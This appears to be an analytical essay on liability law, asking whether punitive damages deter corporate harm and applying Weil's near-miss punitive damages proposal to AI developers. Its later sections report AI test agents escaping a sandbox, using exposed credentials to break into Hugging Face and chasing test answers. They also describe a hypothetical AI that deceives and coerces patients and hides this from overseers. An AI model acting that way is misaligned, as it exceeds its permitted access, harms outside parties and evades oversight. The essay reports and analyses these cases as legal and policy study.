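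Until 1998, whether a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others protected the parent unless it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents with plants in states where courts had used the broader tests the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

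Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that this protection led subsidiaries to release 5 to 9% more toxic waste to the ground. Ground releases, which include waste put in landfills, are the main target of Superfund. The 2020 working paper version used Toxic Release Inventory data from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half of the plants were in areas where the ruling strengthened the parent's protection. The main comparison is between plants with the same parent in the same year, so it excludes anything that affected the whole company equally.

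Several other results suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Emissions did not rise at plants without a parent company, which could not have benefited from the ruling. Releases to air and water, which Superfund largely leaves to other laws, did not clearly change. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, where the ruling should matter because a subsidiary that can afford a clean-up pays for it itself.

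The plants polluted more, though their output and employment hardly changed. They made 15 to 17% fewer of the process changes that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment. In economic terms, they took less care at the same activity level. Investors seem to have seen the ruling as valuable to parent companies. Shares in parents with more plants in the affected areas rose roughly 1% relative to those of other parents in the days around the Supreme Court hearing, though not when the Court announced its decision.

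The size of the effect is uncertain. An early draft by Akey and Appel (2018) put it at nearly 10%. They measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, on which going from zero to 1,000 pounds counts ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. About 85% of the entries for individual chemicals show no ground releases, but the result persisted when they treated these zeros differently. The thousands of plants also fall under only eleven appeals courts, so an unrelated change in one region could have distorted the estimate. However, the estimate stayed positive and significant when they left out any one of the eleven.

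A later ruling, issued in 2008 and involving the company Apex Oil, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for some bankrupt companies to escape clean-up costs, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged the affected companies more, and that pollution fell among those that were close to bankruptcy and released the relevant chemicals.

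A change of this size, 5 to 9%, would not have been statistically significant in Viscusi's comparison of states, where chemical accidents had to differ by about 45%. His failure to find an effect is therefore no reason to think that companies ignore liability. The *Bestfoods* results also cast further doubt on Marchand's estimate that releases were about 50% higher two years after a state capped punitive damages, because that increase is several times the ruling's effect on clean-ups.

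### Workplace injuries and pollution inspections

Workers' compensation makes employers pay for job injuries whether or not they were at fault, usually through insurance. Citing a 1990 book he wrote with Michael J. Moore, Viscusi reports that these programs reduce job fatality rates by one-third, an estimate based on differences between states. The book measured benefits mainly by the share of lost earnings an injured worker could expect to receive. Higher benefits may also encourage workers to report more injuries, but are unlikely to produce false reports of deaths, so fatality rates are a good test of whether the programs improve safety.

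One-third is a large effect, but Viscusi does not say how big a difference in benefits produced it or give a margin of error. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety. This is less of a problem than in his comparison of states with and without punitive damages, because benefits vary across all the states, so the result does not depend on just four of them.

Wesley Magat and Viscusi studied federal limits on industrial waste water in a 1990 article. Viscusi describes discharges as "extremely responsive" to how strictly the EPA enforced the limits, but he gives no figure. Enforcement is regulation rather than liability, though it deters in a similar way because a company expects to pay if it pollutes too much.

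Workers' compensation and pollution enforcement impose fairly predictable costs for injuries and discharges, which can be measured. An employer with a thousand workers can expect several injuries a year, and preventing some of them will lower its costs. An inspector can compare a factory's discharges with its legal limit. Punitive damages are awarded in perhaps one tort case in a thousand, and plaintiffs seeking them often have to prove malice, which injured workers and inspectors do not.

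Part of this contrast may reflect what researchers can detect. A study of thousands of injuries has far more statistical power than a study of a handful of punitive awards, so frequent charges would look more effective even if companies responded just as strongly to rare ones.

Superfund suggests that liability can deter companies even when it is imposed infrequently. A company may receive a clean-up bill decades after it buried the waste, or never. But Superfund liability is strict, so the EPA does not have to show that the company was careless, and a manager can be confident that dumping less reduces the risk. It is harder for a manager to judge how much delaying a repair raises the risk of punitive damages, because that depends on what a jury will think of the reasons for the delay. The difficulty of linking punitive awards to particular decisions may therefore weaken deterrence more than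 the rarity of the awards does.

### When damages exceed what a company owns

The judgment-proof problem limits every kind of liability. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident for which it would be liable, and a precaution would halve that chance.

| Total damages after an accident | Most the company can pay | What the precaution saves the company each year | What it would save a company that could pay in full |
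|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | $1 billion |

The company will pay up to $5 million a year for the precaution whether the damages are $2 billion or $200 billion, because either sum would take everything it has. If the accident would do $200 billion of harm, the precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society, but the company won't spend even $6 million a year on it. Adding punitive damages would not change this, because compensatory damages already exceed the company's assets. The same limit applies to an AI developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for.

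The company's managers may fear bankruptcy enough to spend more than $5 million to avoid it. But they would fear it just as much with damages of $2 billion as with damages of $200 billion, so increasing the damages still adds no deterrence.

Companies sometimes owe more than they can pay. Akey and Appel cite EPA clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

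### Moving the hazard to a company with few assets

A company can also make itself judgment-proof deliberately, by putting its most dangerous work into a separate firm with few assets. Suppose the company in the example could move the risky plant into a subsidiary worth $50 million, which would cost an extra $1.5 million a year. The precaution costs $400,000 a year, and an accident would lead to $200 million in compensatory damages. The table adds the cost of each choice to the company's expected liability.

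| Choice | Yearly cost with compensatory damages only | Yearly cost with a further $300 million in punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant, skip the precaution | $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Keep the plant, buy the precaution | $1.4 million | $2.9 million |
| Move the plant, skip the precaution | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Move the plant, buy the precaution | $2.15 million | $2.15 million |

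If a company faces only compensatory damages, its cheapest choice is to keep the plant and buy the precaution. The threat of punitive damages makes it cheaper to move the plant and skip the precaution, which doubles the chance of an accident. Punitive damages can therefore make a company less careful if it can easily protect its assets.

This works only if courts don't make the parent pay for the subsidiary's liabilities. Courts can hold a parent liable for abusing the corporate form, but legal scholars cited by Akey and Appel found that they rarely do so just because the subsidiary has too little money. After *Bestfoods*, the share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of roughly 4%. Parents may have been keeping less money in their subsidiaries, though the extra pollution could also have hurt the subsidiaries' credit.

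Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this kind of restructuring in a 1990 study, which Marchand describes. Legal changes from the late 1960s had made it easier for workers exposed to hazardous chemicals to recover money from their employers. Ringleb and Wiggins expected large manufacturers to respond by separating dangerous work from safe work. Using data from the 1950s to the 1970s, they concluded that the changes had led to "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small corporations in the US economy.

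The estimate is consistent with companies trying to shield their assets, but it does not show that they did. A new small firm may have had no connection to a large manufacturer. Ringleb and Wiggins acknowledged that courts were also changing other liability rules at the time, and those changes could have encouraged small firms too. Marchand's wording suggests that the 20% refers to small firms in hazardous industries rather than all small firms, which would make the estimate easier to believe. The study also did not measure workers' exposure to chemicals, so it cannot show whether the work became more dangerous when it moved.

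More recent evidence comes from oil and gas wells, which can pollute if nobody plugs them at the end of their lives. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An owner can avoid this cost by selling the well to a small operator that may go bankrupt before plugging it. But owners also have a legitimate reason to sell, since a small operator with lower costs may be able to keep an old well profitable for longer.

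Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be transferred, and to go to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells later produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. If the new owners were better at running old wells, one might expect the wells to produce more. The results are therefore more consistent with an attempt to avoid plugging costs, although some sales were probably motivated by both.

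### Requiring a bond in advance

Texas tried to solve the problem by requiring oil and gas operators to post cash or buy a bond before anything went wrong. The bond was another company's promise to pay up to a set sum if the operator failed to plug its wells. From March 2002, every operator had to meet this requirement when it renewed its annual license. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule began to apply to them.

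Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid their clean-up costs, the rule should have affected them most. The exit rates in Boomhower's online appendix show that it did:

| Size of firm | Left the industry in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
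| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

(Each year runs from March to the following February.)

The number of wells that departing firms abandoned without plugging fell from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones. Output at the smallest 80% of firms dropped by about 5% when the rule took effect for each firm, but did not clearly drop at license renewals in other years.

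The rule made the industry safer partly by making firms more careful and partly by changing who did the drilling. Many small firms produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of their production went to larger firms with better records.

The bonds were small for such a large effect. An operator with up to ten wells needs only a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, and Texas last revised the amounts in 1991. Plugging ten wells would cost $200,000 to $1.8 million at typical prices. The effect may be large partly because the company selling the bond has its own money at risk. It looks at an operator's finances and safety record and charges risky operators more, so a cost that an operator might have escaped through bankruptcy becomes an annual bill. That makes the bond more like workers' compensation than the threat of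 a punitive award.

But a small bond leaves most of the clean-up cost unpaid if the operator fails. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. In 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 wells without a responsible owner, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). The backlog might have been larger without the 2002 rule, so it does not prove that the rule failed. A bond large enough to cover the full cost of plugging would also remove most of the benefit of selling an old well to a firm with no money, since the buyer would have to pay for the bond.

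## What the record predicts for catastrophe-scaled damages against AI developers

An AI system could conceivably do more harm than its developer could pay for, so the threat of larger damages after such a disaster would add no deterrence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. The developer might be bankrupt, the courts might have stopped working, or there might be nobody left to sue. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could have done far more. The amount would depend on the catastrophe the developer had risked.

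### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the hundred patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

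The reasoning resembles Polinsky and Shavell's rule, but the polluter in their case escapes liability because nobody traces the harm to it. An AI developer would escape because the harm was too large for it to pay for.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

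*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could compensate, so *CP*/*CT* is the plaintiff's share of that total. *EP* is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

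The elasticities reflect the condition that precautions that prevent the near miss must also make a catastrophe less likely. In the clinical trial, the developer could train the system to be more honest, which might reduce both risks. Or it could have a nurse call every patient to confirm consent, which would prevent these injuries but leave the system as deceptive as before.

The formula does not guarantee that developers will choose the more useful precaution. It compares each injury's elasticity with the average, so if every near miss had an elasticity of 0.2, the ratio would be 1 and the developer would still owe the full amount. The developer's cheapest response might then be to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely.

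### From a near miss to a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws. According to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026), the agents reached the open internet through a weakness in a server that OpenAI used to download software. They then found exposed credentials and got into Hugging Face while looking for information that would improve their test results.

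IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to such tests. The compensable harm was therefore probably small, but agents that break out of a test and attack another company could have done much more, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

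Under Weil's proposal, a victim would next sue for damages. Hugging Face is not known to have done so. Infobae reports that OpenAI tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack and that Nvidia then agreed to buy the company. A company in this position may have more to gain from a business relationship than from a lawsuit over a modest loss.

The first suit came instead from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, on September 29. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other organizations' systems without permission, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no basis. Even if the group wins, the order would not make OpenAI pay for the catastrophe it might have risked.

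California sued over the attack on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies the state wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. It does not list punitive damages. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, and $88 million if each of the 17,600 actions did.

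The past record applies well to this first step. Punitive damages are rare largely because plaintiffs seldom request them, and even after a famous near miss, the main victim is not known to have requested them. Weil's proposal could change that, because a victim with a small loss would have a claim worth billions. But he has also discussed diverting part of the damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the victim's incentive to sue.

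The law is a further obstacle, because a plaintiff now has to prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control, and proof of that would help show recklessness. In many AI accidents, however, the developer may sincerely have believed the system was safe. Weil would drop the requirement to prove malice or recklessness and also hold developers strictly liable.

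If a legislature adopted catastrophe-scaled damages, past award rates would be a poor guide, because most of them reflect juries' judgments of bad conduct. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says courts are unlikely to make the change themselves, since they did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's similar advice. He has more hope for legislatures, which could also announce the rule before the first accident.

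Legislators have shown more interest in ordinary liability:

- Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act describes federal liability for defective design and failure to warn.
- A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that it had passed one committee but neither house.
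- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. This would not solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay.

As of December 2026, no known bill would adopt punitive damages for near misses. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might prevent states from trying Weil's idea.

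Some plaintiffs are seeking punitive damages from AI developers under existing law. Elbadil's *رجل يقاضي OpenAI ويتهم ChatGPT بمساعدة زوجته على تدبير تسميمه* describes a suit in which a man named James alleges that his wife used ChatGPT for months to plan his poisoning. He asks for compensatory and punitive damages. The suit appears to be *Gates v. OpenAI*, one of 13 complaints filed against the company on October 13 and 14 that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) examine in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight came from state attorneys general, and Iowa's includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

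No jury appears to have awarded punitive damages against a developer of general-purpose AI by December 2026. The Tesla verdict is the closest example.

### How large the award would have to be

Suppose that a deployment carries $1 billion of expected catastrophic cost, such as a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 10% chance of a near miss. If every near miss leads to a paid award, the award must be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion. If only a share *s* of near misses do, the award must be larger:

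Award = $1 billion ÷ (0.10 × *s*)

With a share of 30%, the award must be about $33 billion. With 5%, it must be $200 billion.

Weil's clinical trial example does not make this adjustment. The patients receive $2 billion in total, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. That amount is enough only if the developer was certain to face such an award. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

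His formula can correct for this, depending on how a court measures *CT*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that patients will suffer $10 million of injuries. The expected compensable harm is then $1 million, and if the court uses that figure for *CT*, the patients receive ten times *N* if the injuries happen. But Weil also suggests that a court would find *CT* by estimating the harm the system has actually done. *CT* would then be $10 million, so the patients would receive only *N*, and the developer would again expect to pay a tenth of what it should.

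The awards in the illustration could also far exceed existing constitutional limits. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, a $10 billion award would have a punitive ratio of 1,000 to 1. At 9 to 1, the developer could owe at most $90 million in punitive damages, so it would expect to pay at most $9 million for a $1 billion risk.

Weil says some precedents support high ratios, and in some cases California already lets jurors consider harm that could easily have happened. But Cristian Trout, an independent researcher who has proposed a different scheme, says in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that this unprecedented use of punitive damages may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. In the interview with Filan, Weil suggests that a statute might reduce this problem by giving developers fair warning, but he does not treat the question as settled.

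The record on very large awards is discouraging because courts threw out the biggest ones. A statute with an explicit formula would give judges a firmer basis for upholding a large sum, but a developer facing $10 billion would have a strong incentive to challenge both the statute and each number in the formula.

Such a case could take many years, which would reduce the award's effect on today's decisions. If a company discounts future costs by 20% a year, $10 billion payable in seven years counts as about $2.8 billion now. Interest could offset part of this discount, as it did for the Exxon Valdez award.

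The illustration also assumes a fairly small catastrophic risk. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, according to Filan. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations, and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion. If a near miss had a 10% chance of happening and always led to payment, the award would have to be $800 billion.

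### What a developer could pay

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to go public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30.

| Share of near misses that lead to a paid award | Award needed | Compared with half-year revenue | Compared with cash and short-term investments |
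|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | 0.6 times | 8% |
| 30% | $33 billion | 2 times | 25% |
| 5% | $200 billion | 12 times | 152% |

(The 2026 figures come from interim accounts, which are usually unaudited.)

Anthropic could therefore pay the first award, and probably the second, from money it already has. Its $80.7 billion net loss, highlighted in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), has little effect on its ability to pay. Most of the loss came from a $72.4 billion accounting charge, recorded because investors' rights to obtain shares had become more valuable. The loss from running the business was $693 million.

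A $200 billion award would exceed the company's total assets of $147.4 billion. But it might be able to raise the money by selling new shares, since some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Shareholders with that much to lose would have a strong reason to care about the award.

That valuation is an unreliable basis for deterrence. It had been about $2 trillion a week earlier, and it could fall much further after a near miss that frightened customers and regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, plaintiffs might have to compete with those suppliers for the remaining assets.

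The largest developers can pay much more than most defendants in the older studies, but others cannot. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at a billion dollars, went bankrupt in October 2026. It had faced several suits over the deaths of minors and had serious revenue problems (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A rule that deters only rich companies could move dangerous work to poorer ones, as the small subsidiaries and oil well transfers described earlier suggest.

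Weil would reduce this problem by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The results of the Texas bonding rule for oil wells are encouraging. But Weil tells Filan that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover just the smallest award in the illustration, and only if insurers agreed to cover punitive damages and the law allowed it.

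### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

To calculate *N*, a court must estimate the expected cost of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil suggests testing the system for specific routes to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following a route, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If the tests gave 5% and 2% for a route to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $1 billion (0.05 × 0.02 × $1 trillion). Adding up the expected costs of the tested routes would give a minimum, since the tests would leave other routes out.

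Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, highly variable and based on only part of the available information. He also doubts that suitable near misses will be easy to identify. The resulting awards would give developers only a "very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix.

Weil answers, in the interview with Filan, that juries need to be right only on average. This argument is better than it may sound, because uncertain awards can still deter. His formula ties the award to risk more directly than existing law does, so a developer that could prove it had halved the risk should expect to owe half as much.

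But errors do not average out when a developer cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion and the developer can pay at most $150 billion. Nine juries in ten award $10 billion, and the tenth awards $910 billion. The average award is correct, but the average payment is only $24 billion.

The estimate must also reflect the developer's precautions. If one expert puts the risk at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, a jury may struggle to tell whether a new safeguard reduced the risk by a third. The developer would then pay for the safeguard but get little credit for it in court.

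Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, whether or not officials state it. He adds that a jury would be better placed than a regulator to estimate it, because the jury would know how the system had failed. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that *N* should reflect what the developer could reasonably have known at deployment. The failure may reveal what a proper test would have found, but it may also lead jurors to think the danger was obvious all along.

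The Hugging Face attack shows how difficult this could be. Investigators believed that the agents were trying to get answers to the exercises. OpenAI's experts could argue that agents with such a narrow goal posed little risk of catastrophe. Weil gives that defense some support in Filan's interview, where he says that developers who could show they were confident a system had narrow goals might not have risked anything very bad. The plaintiff's experts could reply that about 700 agents took part and that the next group might pursue a more dangerous goal. The two sides' estimates of *N* could easily differ a thousandfold.

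The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula, in which damages would rise with each feature a system had from a checklist of dangerous ones. This would leave juries with less discretion. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary and that many of the features, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree. The checklist might make awards easier to predict, but it would give developers a reason to avoid the listed features rather than the underlying danger.

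### Cheaper ways to avoid the award

Trout suggests that developers might find "powerful legal teams to be a safer investment than investments in safety". For example, if a developer faces a 50% chance of a $10 billion award after a near miss, lawyers who charge $200 million could lower that chance to 40%, reducing the expected award by $1 billion. The developer can also wait for a near miss before hiring lawyers, whereas it must pay for safety in advance.

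Lawyers would weaken the incentive to invest in safety without eliminating it. A precaution that halved the 10% chance of a near miss would save $250 million in expected damages without the lawyers and $200 million with them. A developer could sensibly buy both the precaution and the lawyers. Trout's objection becomes more serious if lawyers can reliably get the award thrown out, as they did for several companies facing blockbuster awards.

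Trout would have developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts about the risk of various disasters. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards experts for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for each expert as long as enough of the others are honest. The government would use the fees to support safety research.

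Developers would pay the fee on time and without a trial, much like the workers' compensation premiums that seem to have made workplaces safer. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the survey also distinguished between developers, which he suggests it might, the fee would reward smaller models rather than safer ones. He makes a similar criticism of the fees for American nuclear plants, which depended on each plant's maximum output. He also acknowledges that his method needs more testing.

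Developers might also suppress near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a filter blocks most visible misbehavior, lowering the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, but leaves the expected harm from a catastrophe at $1 billion. If the award for a near miss stays at $10 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million.

A court could remove this reward by using *expected* compensable harm in the formula. With near misses ten times rarer, the award would rise to $100 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $1 billion. But if the filter lowered the chance of a near miss to 0.1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could be relied on to pay. Suppressing near misses would therefore become profitable again once they were rare enough.

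The same problem arises if near misses are naturally rare. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount, or $10 trillion if that maximum is $10 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, and developers would have too little reason to prevent larger harms.

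Nobody knows which ratio is realistic. Weil tells Filan that the scheme could work without any near misses, because developers need only expect that one is likely and would be expensive. He accepts that some systems might do enormous harm without warning. In that case, he says, governments may need other measures, such as requiring approval before release, as the US does for new drugs.

Large penalties could also discourage developers from reporting what they find. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim. But if each report might be used to support a $10 billion award, a developer would have more reason to stay silent, and much more reason not to call an incident a warning shot. Earlier evidence that written risk analyses lead to larger punitive awards also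 supports this concern.

### What moved OpenAI in 2026

A company's directors would find a $10 billion award hard to ignore, whereas most awards in the older record were too small to matter much to a large company. The leading AI developers are few, and journalists, researchers and state officials watch them closely, so the developers' executives would not need court statistics to learn that a competitor had paid billions.

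Filan asks what the proposal would do about companies whose leaders doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such a company would not expect a near miss, so it would not expect to pay damages for one. Weil concedes the point and relies on insurers, who would demand evidence of safety whatever the executives believed.

The events after the Hugging Face attack show how one developer behaved before any known punitive judgment in the industry:

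| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes an account and says it is tightening its test environments, internet access and monitoring |
| September 20 | Another agent allegedly escapes during a training run and contacts an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI abandons the release of a new model for safety reasons |
| September 29 | The nonprofit sues over the July attack |
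| October | California serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues |

OpenAI announced stronger safeguards a month before the first lawsuit over the attack, and it had held back the new model by the time the suit was filed. It therefore acted without a verdict or even a lawsuit. Public embarrassment, pressure from governments and its own concern about the agents could all have contributed. Infobae reports that industry executives, including OpenAI's president, were discussing voluntary safety standards with the Trump administration around the same time.

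The threat of liability may also have contributed, since OpenAI's lawyers could have warned it about lawsuits as soon as the attack became public. The order of events doesn't show how much each influence mattered, and it covers only what happened after a warning incident. Any threat of liability that existed in July did not prevent the attack, and the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally limit its agents' hacking.

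The new safeguards did not fully solve the problem either. California alleges that during the September incident, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. Closing the route the agents used in July would not necessarily have made them less inclined to look for another. Weil's elasticity condition is meant to address this situation.

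OpenAI also faces claims that could reach its directors even without punitive damages. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion over alleged harm to children. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting. Anthropic's 2025 costs included a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, about a third of its revenue that year. Such claims make developers pay for harm they have allegedly already done, so they may encourage safer chatbots but do little about uninsurable risks.

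Competition limits how far any developer will slow down by itself. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of advanced models out of concern about AI's potential harm. But as Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own and slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A damages rule that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because careless competitors would have to pay for their own risks.

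It would not do so for competitors beyond the reach of the courts. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that plaintiffs might not be able to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. He also expects liability to have little influence on governments, which matters if they take over the leading developers as the technology becomes more powerful.
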